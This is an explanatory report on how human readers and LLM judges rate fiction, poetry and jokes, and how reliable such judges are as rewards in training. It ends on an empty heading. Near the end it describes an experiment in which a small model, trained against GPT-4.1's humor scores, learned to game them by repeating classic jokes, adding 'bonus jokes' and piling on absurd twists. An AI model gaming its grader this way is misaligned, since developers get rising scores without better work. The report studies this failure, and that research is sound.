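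The objection to the categories is serious, because a reader who has to score a poem's atmosphere may have no chance to say that the whole poem is a cliché. The objection to the readers is weaker, at least as a criticism of the data. If people who rarely read poetry prefer the imitations, that preference is real, and it matters a good deal to a company whose customers are mostly people like them.

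In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) analyzed five existing datasets with 1,471 stories and 101 critics, students and general readers. They think studies disagree about whether AI writes as well as people largely because readers value different things, rather than because of any quality in the texts themselves.

### What each group responds to

Ease of reading is the most common explanation for the general readers' choices. In La Nación's *Los lectores prefieren las historias creadas por una IA*, Weisberg suggests that people find AI stories easier to follow because ChatGPT tends to express themes directly, while human authors are subtler. Readers of the AI poems also said the poems were easier to understand. The second of the two funeral openings is likewise easier to follow than the first, where someone reading quickly may not bother to work out the narrator's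 feelings from a shirt button.

Ease cannot be the whole explanation, because general readers gave higher creativity ratings to five-sentence stories with more complex language, including those that simply had more words. The experts paid more attention to complexity of meaning. Perhaps general readers reward whatever they notice in one quick reading, which could be a clear theme in one test and impressive vocabulary in another. That would fit both results, but nobody has tested it directly.

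There is better evidence about what trained readers dislike. In the imitation experiment, trained readers chose an excerpt less often the more confidently Pangram, an AI detector, classified it as machine-written. General readers showed no such aversion. Clichés accounted for about 16% of the effect on trained readers, and all three stylistic features the researchers examined accounted for about 25%, leaving about three-quarters unexplained. After fine-tuning, Pangram flagged 3% of the AI excerpts instead of 97%, and the trained readers' aversion largely disappeared.

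Chakrabarty and colleagues quote the novelist Vauhini Vara, who calls ChatGPT's voice "polite, predictable, inoffensive, upbeat". A reader who wants to relax could regard most of those words as praise. Someone who has spent two years in writing workshops has read hundreds of competent drafts and seen predictability so often that it may bother her more, as Hume would have expected of a practiced reader.

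Training can also give people the habits of a particular school. In the imitation experiment, the same small group of writers wrote the human excerpts and gave the expert verdicts. They may have recognized and favored the kind of prose that their programs teach, though they still chose the fine-tuned excerpts over one another's work. A group of 28 people from American writing programs cannot represent critics in general, let alone critics in other languages.

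### What short excerpts and paid readers leave out

A 450-word passage can show whether a writer controls a voice. Chakrabarty and colleagues defend the length on that ground and acknowledge that the models they tested could not sustain plot, theme and quality over thousands of words. An excerpt cannot show whether an ending follows from what came before or whether a character is still interesting after 200 pages. Readers in these experiments also judged the text on a first reading, which Hume thought unreliable, and none were asked to reread it a month later.

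A reader of one story also cannot tell how much it resembles others. In the five-sentence stories, the phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in the models' work, while no five-word phrase appeared more than twice in the human stories. Each use may be harmless, so a person who reads one such story has no reason to mark it down, and nothing in her choices would train a reward model to do so.

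Paid participants read to the end because that is their job, so their ratings do not show whether they would otherwise have opened the story, finished it or recommended it to a friend. But payment does not seem to be why readers prefer AI writing, since volunteers preferred it in two quizzes. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages and 54% preferred the AI ones. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* describes a similar quiz by the fantasy author Mark Lawrence, whose blog readers rated eight stories of about 350 words and also preferred those by AI. However, the readers in both quizzes were self-selected, and they too read short texts.

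Holloway's *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings*, however, reports that Chakrabarty also studied more than 14,000 self-published books and found lower sales for those with signs of AI generation. The writing itself may have put buyers off, but authors who rely on AI may also spend less on editing, covers and advertising, and the figures cannot separate these causes.

Book buyers also usually know, or think they know, who wrote what they are reading. In experiments described in University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, people rated the same ChatGPT text an average of 6.2% lower when told that AI had been involved. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) treats the supposed author as part of a text's meaning, in line with a long tradition in literary studies. A letter about a father's funeral, for example, means something different if the death was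 invented. Whether the lower ratings reflect prejudice or a difference in meaning matters less for training than for publishing, because both texts in a preference pair usually come from models, so a general distaste for AI authorship gives raters no reason to prefer one over the other.

### Whose preference counts

A developer who trains on preferences has to decide whose preferences to collect, and that decision can change which writing wins. In the imitation experiment, three trained readers and 19 general readers judged each pair of human and prompted-model excerpts. If the developer counted every reader's choice on quality equally, the AI excerpts would win 53% of the time. If she gave the two groups equal weight, the human excerpts would win 58% of the time. The human excerpts come out ahead once trained readers supply more than about a quarter of the total weight, but the excerpts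 themselves don't determine what that weight should be.

General readers cost less to hire than trained writers. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid trained writers $7.50 for each comparison of quality, enough to pay a general reader for half an hour at the rate they used on Prolific. Developers can also justify using general readers because most people who ask a chatbot for a story have no training in creative writing, and it would be odd to give them prose that only specialists enjoy. But some of them want to learn to write, or to publish what they get, and a model trained to please people who read quickly may serve them badly.

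Expert panels do not remove the difficulty. According to Digital Trends' *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher*, online readers accused three of the five winners of the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. A detection tool supported the accusation, but a separate check by the prize's publisher was inconclusive. If the accusation is right, experienced judges gave prizes to the kind of writing that trained readers in the experiment mostly rejected. The judges may also have read stories that came from newer models or that people had carefully revised.

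Instead of averaging readers' preferences, a developer could train one judge on experts and another on general readers, or let users state what they want and reward the model for following their wishes. This would make the choice of whose preferences count visible, but the developer would still need a default for the many people who type only "write me a story about a funeral." When a company uses thumbs-up clicks as a reward, as OpenAI did in April 2025, the users who click most set that default.

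## LLM judges compared with human readers of fiction and poetry

Asking people to compare stories is slow and expensive, so developers often ask a language model instead. This works only if the model usually chooses the story that readers would choose. Published agreement rates range from about 50%, which is no better than chance, to 92%. Much of that range comes from differences in the texts and questions rather than in the quality of the judges.

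### Votes on Reddit stories

On the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, users post story prompts, others write stories in response, and readers vote for the stories they like. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) used these votes to build a test of 2,480 preference pairs. Both stories in a pair answer the same prompt, and the one with more votes counts as the readers' choice. The stories all date from 2023 or later and average 550 words.

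Vote totals alone would make a poor test, because earlier stories have more time to collect votes and long stories tend to win. The researchers dropped stories with fewer than 10 votes and pairs whose totals differed by less than 25%, then kept only pairs in which the winner had appeared later, so a head start could not explain its lead. The longer story still won 65% of the time, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. The filtering made a difference, since small reward models trained on far more pairs without all of these steps scored only 65% to 70% on the test. The model trained without the length step strongly preferred the longer story in most cases.

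Ten untrained LLM judges then read each pair in both orders and named the better story. Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with the votes most often, on 73% of pairs. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini agreed on 70% or 71%, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B on only 58%. The researchers helped the judges by trying several sets of instructions on other pairs and using the most accurate. Some of the sets told the judge to predict which story Reddit users would prefer.

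Models trained on people's votes did better. Fein and colleagues built a second set of 43,827 pairs from older stories and used it to train several reward models. The best, based on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, matched the votes on 78% of pairs. Without this training, a model of that size had done only a little better than chance, so training on human votes raised accuracy more than using a much larger model, Claude, did. A generative reward model that named only the winner also reached about 78%. When the researchers trained such models to write out their reasons first, using explanations from GPT-4.1 as examples, accuracy fell to 72%.

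The trained models had learned what one audience likes, so their lead over Claude (78% to 73%) need not mean that Claude has worse taste. The researchers read 50 pairs and found that winning stories often had a twist, a surprising joke or clever wordplay, while losing ones were often dry or confusing. They also acknowledge that Reddit's users are reported to be disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged. A developer with a different audience would need that audience's votes to get the same benefit.

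People wrote all the stories in this test, but a judge used in training has to choose between stories written by a model. To check whether the results carried over, the researchers had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used their Llama reward model to pick the best and worst story for each prompt. They showed these pairs to 46 online workers in the United States and Britain, and 10 to 13 people judged each pair. The workers preferred the story the reward model had picked as best 57% of the time and the one it had picked as worst 41%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed at chance as a judge.

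That is a small margin between the best and worst of 64 stories. Part of the reason may be that general readers disagree so much about AI writing that no judge could match them very often. But a reward model that scores 78% on Reddit stories is much less useful for ranking GPT-4o's output.

### Pairs without obvious faults

Some stories lose votes for obvious reasons, such as having too many characters to keep apart. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance and elsewhere, describes WritingPreferenceBench, a test that tries to remove such reasons and leave only differences in creativity, style and emotional effect. It has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts, in genres including fiction, poetry, scripts, humor and advertising.

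Twenty models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the texts. An automatic filter removed about 15% of them for bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the prompt. Annotators with eight hours of training then scored the texts from 0 to 3, where a 2 meant competent but predictable and a 3 meant creative enough to publish. The test included a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better, the scores differed by at least a point, and the texts were similar in length.

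Four standard reward models chose the annotators' favorite 52.7% of the time on average, and 14 untrained LLM judges did so 53.9% of the time. The paper's summary contrasts these figures with 81.8% for generative reward models. However, that number belongs to one model on the English pairs only:

| Reward model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative | 81.8% | 73.3% |
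| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Standard | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Standard | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Standard | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| AceMath-7B | Standard | 46.8% | 53.5% |

The three generative models average 65% across the two languages. In English, the second best does no better than RM-Mistral-7B, which gives a score without writing reasons. *Beyond Correctness* concludes that judging style well may require a model to reason before it decides, but only one of the three models did very well, which is weak evidence for that, and the Reddit experiment found the opposite.

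One model matched the annotators on 82% of the English pairs, so their choices follow a pattern that a judge can detect, and disagreement among people cannot explain why most judges scored near 50%. But the pattern may not be literary merit. The lengths of the winning English texts varied about three times as much as those of the losing ones, so length may still have given a clue to the winner.

The figures for single genres are less reliable. AceMath, a reward model built for mathematics, chose correctly on 18% of the Chinese poetry pairs, and Skywork-Gemma on 82%, but nearly all the scores for Chinese poetry are multiples of one-eleventh, which suggests that there were only about 11 pairs. The English poetry scores are consistent with a set of 25 pairs. The English results for AceMath and Skywork-Gemma are also identical in seven of the eight genres, probably because of a copying error.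 Leaving out either model's results would raise the average for standard reward models by less than a point.

Among models not trained as judges, ByteDance's own Doubao-1.5-Pro did best, scoring 68.7% in English. Models that reason at length before answering, such as Claude 4 Opus and OpenAI's o3, did no better than the others.

Newer judges have not done better on these pairs. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on a sample of 526 of the texts in both languages. GPT-5.2 chose the annotators' favorite 52.7% of the time, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 58.4% and GLM-5.1 59.1%. The older and smaller Qwen3-32B did better than all three, at 63.9%. Differences of a few points could be luck in a sample of this size, but a judge that could reliably tell creative writing from merely competent writing would have scored far higher.

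A rubric made little difference on the creative pairs. It raised GPT-5.2's score to 57.2%, left DeepSeek's unchanged and slightly lowered GLM's. On a set of Chinese research reports in the same benchmark, a rubric raised GPT-5.2's score from 47% to 71%. This roughly fits Sibley's argument, since a reader can check a report for coverage and sources without literary taste.

### Scores for single texts

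Developers often have an LLM judge score one text at a time. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) tested this on 100 human stories from the same Reddit forum and 100 stories by five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. People rated each story from 1 to 5 on creativity and ten related qualities, such as originality, surprise and value. The judge, Llama-3.3-70B, used the same definitions and scale, and scored each quality separately so that one score would not influence the next. Neither the people nor the judge knew who had written each story.

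People rated the two sets about equally on nine of the eleven qualities and rated the AI stories higher on the other two, elaboration (richness of detail) and authenticity (the sense of a genuine personal voice). The LLM judge scored the AI stories higher on all eleven. It gave every AI story 5 out of 5 for creativity, originality, value, fluency, effectiveness and elaboration, while people's average ratings for those qualities were between 3.1 and 3.6.

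The judge's creativity scores were near the top of the scale, which makes them hard to compare with people's. The judge gave human stories an average of 4.90 and AI stories 5.00, while people gave them 3.16 and 3.27, so the gaps are almost the same. But the judge's preference for AI stories was much larger on other qualities, such as novelty, where it scored them 0.7 points higher and people scored them only 0.15 points higher. A judge that gives every AI story full marks also can't help a developer choose between two of them. Asking it to compare the two would force a choice, but that choice might be no better than a guess.

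The judge's scores did vary among the human stories, but they were only weakly related to people's scores. Tutone and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two judges put the stories in the same order and around 0 when their orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise, so a developer could not have used the judge's surprise scores to predict which stories surprised readers.

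Unreliable human ratings account for part of the low correlations. Each story had only 2.2 ratings on average. If two readers' ratings typically correlate at 0.3, the average of 2.2 ratings has a reliability of about 0.49, and even a perfect judge could not achieve a correlation above roughly 0.7 with it. A correlation of 0.01 is still far below that limit. Translation may also have hidden real differences between the human and AI stories. Nine in ten readers were native Italian speakers, and they had the option of reading every story in Italian. The models had translated their own stories, and Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human ones, so many readers may have read the human stories in an AI's words.

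Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, found a similar pattern in very short Persian literary texts, often a single sentence such as (in translation) "The sea of my heart is overflowing with the waves of your eyes". People wrote half of the 200 texts and GPT-3.5 wrote the other half. Five annotators and seven models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored the texts from 1 to 3. On average, the correlation between the models' scores and people's was about 0.4 for originality and 0.07 for attractiveness, the quality closest to whether a reader likes the line.

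The researchers tried to improve the judges by showing them scored examples, taking a vote among several models and having models debate one another, but none of these consistently helped. Simple word statistics did about as well as the best judge, or better, on originality, number of ideas and elaboration. A judge's originality score may therefore add little to what a program could calculate from the vocabulary. However, such measures could not replace human readers for the longer Reddit stories. An automatic "creativity index", which checks how much of a story's wording already appears on the web, had a correlation of only 0.07 with people's ratings of creativity.

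Christoph Heilig gave GPT models pseudo-literary nonsense to judge, and they rated it highly. The philosopher Henry Shevlin replied that people have similar weaknesses. This is a fair point, and Hume similarly warned that florid writing can please on a first reading. But a reader who falls for nonsense can reread it or hear from someone who did not, while a developer who relies on a single model as the judge has no other reader to catch its mistakes.

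### Self-preference and the effect of labels

An LLM judge shows self-preference if it favors text written by itself or by similar models. Tutone and colleagues use the term for their result, but the judge, Llama-3.3-70B, wrote none of the stories it scored. Their result is better described as a preference for AI writing in general.

One possible cause is familiarity. The researchers measured how predictable each story was to the judge, using the probabilities it assigned to the words. The judge tended to give more predictable stories higher scores for originality and novelty. This doesn't prove that predictability caused the higher scores, because AI stories may be more predictable and also score higher for some other reason. Among the AI stories alone, predictability and scores were almost unrelated, as expected when nearly all of them had full marks.

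Judges do not always prefer AI writing, however. For *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*, Wouter Haverals and Meredith Martin of Princeton University used the French writer Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells a trivial incident on a bus in 99 ways. They took 30 of the retellings in English translation, including a sonnet, a dream and a version in Cockney, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Thirteen models and 556 people chose which of the two versions better matched the intended style.

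Some saw no labels, some saw correct labels and some saw labels that the researchers had swapped, so that Queneau's text appeared as GPT-4's and GPT-4's as Queneau's. The percentages show how often each group chose the text that GPT-4 had really written:

| Labels | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

The models had no preference for AI writing when the texts were unlabeled, but they strongly preferred whichever text was labeled as human. Swapping the labels changed the models' choices by 34 percentage points and people's by 14. All 13 models were more sensitive to the labels than people were, and the effect remained when the labels were just "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", or credited one text to an award-winning AI. In a second experiment, 14 models judged texts written by the same 14 models, and swapping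 the labels changed their choices by 26 points. Haverals and Martin suggest that the models learned people's prejudice against machine creativity from their training data.

The unlabeled result seems to conflict with the Llama judge's preference for AI stories, but the two experiments had little in common. The human writing came from Queneau, a celebrated author, in one and from mostly amateur Reddit writers in the other. GPT-4 worked from one-line instructions and is older than the models that wrote the AI stories. Matching a Cockney accent is also a narrower aim than being creative. The results are compatible if judges like polished, conventional prose, which amateurs often fail to produce and Queneau often avoided on purpose, but neither experiment tested that explanation.

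A developer who compares human writing with a model's can easily leave out authorship labels, but would also have to delete any lines that reveal the source, such as an opening line that introduces the story as a rewrite. Haverals and Martin deleted such lines from GPT-4's versions.

### Narrow questions and reference texts

Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) report much better agreement in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*. They labeled 100 short stories by hand and compared their labels with their LLM judge's. People agreed with one another 91.6% of the time, and the judge agreed with people 89.9% of the time, so on this measure the judge was almost as good as another person.

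The labels recorded whether a story followed the prompt, was coherent, reached an ending and avoided comments addressed to the user, as well as its genre, tone and style, but not whether it was good. High agreement is easy to achieve on some of these questions because nearly all stories get the same answer. If 95 of 100 stories have a proper ending, answering "complete" every time will be right 95% of the time. The LLM judge scored 94.1% on completeness, while the human labelers agreed on every story.

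The results for genre are more impressive. With nine genres to choose from, the judge agreed with people on 82.7% of stories, while people agreed with one another on 80.6%. The judge had a small advantage because the researchers compared it with the combined human label, which is less erratic than any one person's. Still, the result is good evidence that a model can identify a story's genre about as reliably as a person can. This is useful for a developer who wants stories in many genres, but genre labels can't be used to decide which of two stories in the same genre is better.

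A reference text can help an LLM judge assess whole pieces of writing. In *RAVEL*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected professional fiction, essays, reports and contracts, and derived from each text an instruction that could have produced it. Models then responded to the instructions, and GPT-5.2 scored the responses using a rubric and a reference text. The reference was usually the professional original, but the researchers had replaced about a tenth of the originals with model texts that experts preferred.

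To check this judge, the researchers asked 36 people with a background in writing to rate responses from 1 to 5, then counted how often GPT-5.2 ranked two responses in the same order as these raters did. For complete pieces written from a short instruction, the rankings matched 92% of the time. Agreement fell to 72% without the rubric and to 56% without the reference text. There were 50 instructions of this kind, apparently with about one pair of responses for each. If so, the true value for the 56% result could easily be anywhere from 42% to 70%, but the drop from 92% is too large to be due to chance.

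The gain comes from more human judgment, because people had to write the original and decide that it was worth imitating. It is also hard to extend to ordinary use, since a person who asks a chatbot for a story about a funeral has no finished version to give the judge. A judge that compares each draft with one good story may also mark down a draft that is good in a different way, which matters more for fiction than for contracts.

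With the Persian texts, a different kind of reference made judges less reliable than when they scored each line alone. Modarres and colleagues asked models whether one line was better than another, and the verdicts depended heavily on which line they used for comparison. This is consistent with the earlier finding, because knowing how a professional handled the same task tells a judge much more than seeing another sentence on the same theme, such as longing.

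### The same judge on different tests

Several of these judges appear in more than one test. Comparing the same model's results across tests is more informative than comparing one judge on Reddit stories with a different judge on advertising copy, which cannot show why the results differ.

Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open model from Google, was the judge that agreed with people on about 90% of labels for short stories. It was also one of the untrained judges on the Reddit pairs, where it matched the votes 66% of the time. Both sets of stories were written for prompts from the same forum. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, since guessing gives 50% on pairs and much more on a question such as completeness. But the difference suggests that the model can tell what kind of story it is reading far better than it can tell how much readers will like it.

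GPT-5.2 scored 92% in one study and 52.7% in another, but it had a reference text when it scored 92%. Without the reference, its score in that study fell to 56%. The unaided model was therefore only slightly above chance in both studies, although they used different texts and different expert raters. Its success with a reference shows that it can recognize which text is closer to a good example, but developers cannot assume that it would find the better text without one.

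In the Reddit study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy dropped from 73% on human writing to chance on AI writing. Stories by different people vary enormously in skill, subject and effort, while 64 attempts at one prompt by the same model are likely to be much more alike and to have fewer glaring faults. The judges of Persian texts also did worse on AI writing, with an average correlation with people on overall creativity of 0.34 for human texts and 0.20 for those by GPT-3.5. In training, a judge normally has to rank several drafts by one model, and its score on human stories will tend to overstate how well it can do that.

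This may also be the main reason judges did so much worse on WritingPreferenceBench than on the Reddit pairs. Its texts all came from models, and the filter had removed the obviously faulty ones. These two differences occurred together, so their separate effects are unknown. The human standards differed as well. Thousands of Reddit users voted for stories they enjoyed, while a few trained annotators looked for originality and marked down predictable work. An LLM judge could match one group better simply because it favors the same qualities.

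The age of the models is a further reason for caution. The untrained judges on the Reddit pairs were all models from early 2025 or before, and the version of the study published in March 2026 still lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the best of them. GPT-4 wrote the texts compared with Queneau's, and GPT-3.5, which is older still, wrote half of the Persian texts. The Llama model that gave full marks to so many AI stories is also older than the models that wrote them. Tutone and colleagues chose it because it was open and affordable to run, and they note that newer commercial models might be biased to a different degree. The retest by Chen and colleagues used judges from 2026, so at least the poor results on matched creative texts are not just due to old models.

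## Humor: what large archives of votes show

Most tests of judges on fiction have only a few readers for each text, so a judge's low score can mean either that the judge is poor or that the readers disagree with each other. It is easier to tell which with jokes, because people can react to a joke in seconds, and magazines and websites have therefore gathered millions of votes. Jokes also get less funny when repeated, so a model can't keep amusing people by reusing the ones they liked best.

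### The New Yorker caption contest

Every week *The New Yorker* publishes a cartoon without a caption and invites readers to supply one. In 2015, the editors picked three finalists each week and readers voted for the winner. *Humor in Collective Discourse* (2015), an early paper on the contest, ranked captions automatically by properties such as originality, sentiment and concreteness, then asked online workers which of the top-ranked captions were funnier.

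In later contests, readers have also rated the entries online as "funny", "somewhat funny" or "unfunny". *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (2022) compiled more than 114 million of these ratings, covering 1.5 million captions from about 250 contests. Captions average about 75 ratings each, but the website doesn't spread the ratings evenly, and some captions have thousands.

The same paper tested models on three tasks: matching a caption to its cartoon, picking the better of two captions, and explaining the joke. Models were mediocre at picking the better caption. *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best earlier models, versions of GPT-4, were right about 67% of the time. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a collection of difficult tests, gives about 70% for GPT-4 Turbo and replaces the pairs with a harder task: finding one top-ten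 caption among others ranked around 1000.

### Explaining a joke and predicting the vote

Zhou and colleagues used 379 contests, 279 for training and 100 for testing. In their easier pairs, one caption came from the crowd's top ten and the other from places 1000 to 1009. Since readers send in more than 6,000 captions a week, even the lower one was in the top fifth. The harder pairs matched a caption from places 30 to 39 with one from places 300 to 309. The models read a description of each cartoon instead of seeing it. GPT-4o wrote the descriptions, and the team corrected errors in 89 of the 379 beforehand.

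OpenAI's o1-preview then explained why each caption was funny, and the team's humor expert found that more than 85% of the explanations captured the joke. But o1, the full version of that model, chose the crowd's favorite in only 69% of the easier pairs, and no model did better unless it was trained on the votes. GPT-4o scored 67.3%, even with o1-preview's explanations, five worked examples and instructions to answer as a particular kind of reader. The team had tried nine such personas on 200 sample pairs. The best, a female lawyer, raised accuracy by three points, which could easily be luck, and a persona based on the magazine's former cartoon editor didn't help.

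The explanations may have helped so little partly because the team's prompt called each caption "the winning caption" and asked why it was funny, so o1-preview had to make a case for the losing captions too. Similarly, a person can explain exactly how a pun works without finding it funny, and her explanation does little to predict whether anyone else will laugh.

Explaining a joke is also closer to a verifiable task than judging whether it is funny, which has no correct answer. An explanation of a pun on two meanings of "bank", for example, is wrong if it misses one of them. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a study of jokes ranging from puns to topical humor, treats human-written explanations as the correct answers and has an LLM judge compare models' explanations with them.

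Training on the votes made a much larger difference. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 5,580 pairs from the training contests. They also asked five well-known figures from the contest's world, including cartoonists and editors, to choose the funnier caption in pairs from 50 of the test contests. The percentages show how often each chose the caption that the crowd had ranked higher:

| Judge | Easier pairs | Harder pairs |
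|---|---|---|
| o1, prompted | 69.0% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 67.3% | 53.9% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on votes | 82.4% | 63.2% |
| Five experts, average | 78.0% | 61.6% |
| Five experts, majority vote | 84.0% | 66.0% |
| Best single expert | 85.3% | 68.0% |

The paper claims at one point that the fine-tuned model outperforms the best expert, but the expert did better in the paper's own figures. That expert, Bob Mankoff, created the contest and co-wrote the paper. The gaps between the model and the experts are small enough to be due to chance, but the gap between the fine-tuned and prompted versions of GPT-4o is too large for that, at least on the easier pairs.

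The training set of 5,580 pairs is small, as the phrase "small-scale" in the paper's title suggests, but the pairs depend on rankings that took far more human effort. If the training contests drew as many ratings as those in the 2022 collection, about 445,000 each, the rankings are based on more than 120 million ratings. A developer who wanted the same result for wedding speeches would have no such archive.

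### Crowds and professionals

The experts' scores also show how far professional taste agrees with the crowd's. A typical expert disagreed with the crowd on more than one in five of the easier pairs. On the harder pairs, where the crowd had ranked both captions in the top few hundred, the experts matched the crowd's choice only moderately more often than they would have by guessing. Professionals and ordinary readers can therefore agree about which captions are weaker but disagree about which of the good ones is best, much as the professional designers agreed about faults but differed over finished work.

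Some of the experts' disagreement with the crowd may reflect a taste they share. If each expert had matched the crowd 78% of the time and their misses had been unrelated, the majority of the five would have matched it about 93% of the time, because individual misses would cancel out. The actual figure was 84%. Zhou and colleagues also report strong agreement among the experts. But the pairs the experts judged came from only 50 contests, and some may have been close calls that divided everyone, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

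### How much of the vote can be put into words

If readers' votes followed criteria that someone could write down, a rubric might replace most of the voting. Spangher, Huang and colleagues tested this in seven fields, from mathematics to fiction, in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026). Their humor data include about 384,000 jokes with about 76 million votes.

For each field they built three predictors. One used only programs, such as a count of words. Another added criteria that an LLM judge scored, such as whether a joke misdirects the reader before its reveal. The third was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which they trained on the texts and votes themselves as well as on the scores for the criteria. They tried to remove misleading clues such as the time of posting, and measured each predictor by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly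 chosen popular text above a randomly chosen unpopular one. Guessing gives 0.5, so the share of the predictable preference that the written criteria capture is:

share = (AUC with criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of trained model − 0.5)

The share was about 85% for upvotes on the Reddit forum r/Jokes and 57% for votes on Reddit stories. The researchers had expected humor to be one of the hardest fields to put into words. The two best criteria for jokes were shareability and misdirection, though each alone had an AUC of only about 0.61.

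This is evidence that taste can sometimes be described, at least for short jokes and a large crowd. But judging jokes is still not a verifiable task. In humor, programs alone captured only 34% of what the criteria captured, the lowest figure in any of the seven fields. An LLM judge had to apply the other criteria, including whether people would share the joke, and the researchers needed the votes to find and weight them all. The 85% is also a share of what the trained model could predict, not of everything that makes one joke more popular than another.

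When Spangher and colleagues compared kinds of judgment across all the fields, written criteria captured most of the predictable preference when experts had picked the best works from a pool, and least when a crowd had voted. So a rubric may come closer to replacing a prize jury than to replacing an audience.

### Judges on jokes written by models

The caption and Reddit archives consist mostly of jokes written by people. In training, a judge has to rank jokes written by models, and the available tests on those are small. For *HumorGen* (2026), three people each judged 60 pairs of jokes based on news headlines. All three agreed on only 31.7% of the pairs, compared with 25% expected by chance. On average, two of them agreed on about 54% of the pairs, almost the same as two general readers judging the quality of literary excerpts. The LLM judge matched the human consensus on 35 of the 60 pairs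 (58.3%). Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in eight.

*HumorRank* (2026) compared Llama-3.3-70B with two human raters on 90 pairs of jokes, all meant to be funny. The model agreed with the raters about as often as they agreed with each other, and the difference was not statistically significant. This result is more encouraging for LLM judges, but 90 pairs are too few to rule out a sizable difference. Matching human agreement is also a weak standard if people agree as little as they did in *HumorGen*.

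The Japanese study *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2025) used Oogiri, a game in which players give funny answers to a prompt. The researchers sorted people's answers into high, middle and low tiers and asked three models to rate them. GPT-4.1 predicted the order correctly 50.9% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 51.9% and Claude Sonnet 4 54.1%. Guessing would give 17% if the models had to order all three tiers, but 50% if the researchers counted pairs, so the figures could mean a moderate ability or almost none.

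The study also included answers unrelated to the prompt. People consistently rated these as unfunny, but the models gave them high scores. Irrelevant answers are surprising, and the models may have treated their surprise as wit. This error might not matter much in ordinary use, because few people give unrelated answers, but it matters a great deal when another model is trained to get high scores.

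### The funniest joke according to GPT-4.1

In 2025, a user of the forum LessWrong posted an informal experiment, *Generating the funniest joke with RL according to GPT-4.1*. A small model, Qwen3-8B, wrote jokes and GPT-4.1 scored them, with no human preferences in the reward. The model was trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several outputs for the same prompt and makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

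At first, GPT-4.1 rated only how funny each joke was, on a scale from 1 to 5. Qwen soon did little but repeat classic jokes. Because GPT-4.1 scored each joke separately, repeating one did not lower the reward.

The author then gave GPT-4.1 a detailed rubric that included originality. The scores rose steadily, but the jokes became absurd. Qwen also learned to add "bonus jokes" at the end, which GPT-4.1 rewarded. One joke with a tiny alien spaceship in it got 6 out of 10 for humor and 7 for originality, which the author thought far too generous.

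The author thought originality had too much weight, so they went back to a single humor score and told GPT-4.1 to take originality into account. The scores rose again, up to 9 out of 10. GPT-4.1 gave high scores to jokes about people being swindled by the devil, including one about a timeshare in hell, so the author restarted the training from an earlier point. After a few hours, it produced the winning joke, which starts with a cat and a laser pointer, moves through wizardry, a portal to a "Realm of Snacks" and mice forming a union, and ends with a message on LinkedIn.

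No one had asked Qwen for absurd jokes, and the author concluded that it had learned to write what GPT-4.1 scored highly. That seems right, because the reward for originality went to unexpected turns even when they served no purpose in the joke, and adding such turns is much easier than writing a good punchline. GPT-4.1 was also one of the three judges in the Oogiri study, where irrelevant answers earned high scores.

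Better instructions did not reliably fix the problem. One commenter reported that Claude 3.7 first gave the winning joke 6 out of 10. When told that it would see good and bad jokes and should be honest, it gave the joke a 3 and a fair criticism. Another commenter tried the same and still got a 7. A third asked OpenAI's o4-mini for a joke that saved all its humor for the end, and got a long story about tracing the family history of a sourdough starter. The commenter couldn't understand the joke, but GPT-4o and Claude both rated it above the most popular joke ever posted on the Reddit forum r/CleanJokes.

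The experiment used one small model as the writer and one judge, and the verdict that the results were not funny came only from the author and some commenters. A panel of readers might have liked the cat more than they did, and a newer judge might have scored it lower. But the rising scores did not show that the jokes were getting better. *jokegen2 1t rl*, a personal project that trained a much larger model to write jokes, ran into a similar problem and added a rule to its rubric against signaling laughter. Without the rule, the model would learn to end every joke with something like "lmao".

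A judge trained on votes might be harder to exploit. Zhou and colleagues suggest using their fine-tuned model to improve caption writing, and Lange (2026), in *Generating humor with information-theoretic reward signals*, trained a model to write captions and headlines using reward models built from human preferences. However, the fine-tuned model scored 82.4% on captions by people who were not writing for it, and that score may not hold for captions optimized to be rated highly by it.

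### What the votes leave out

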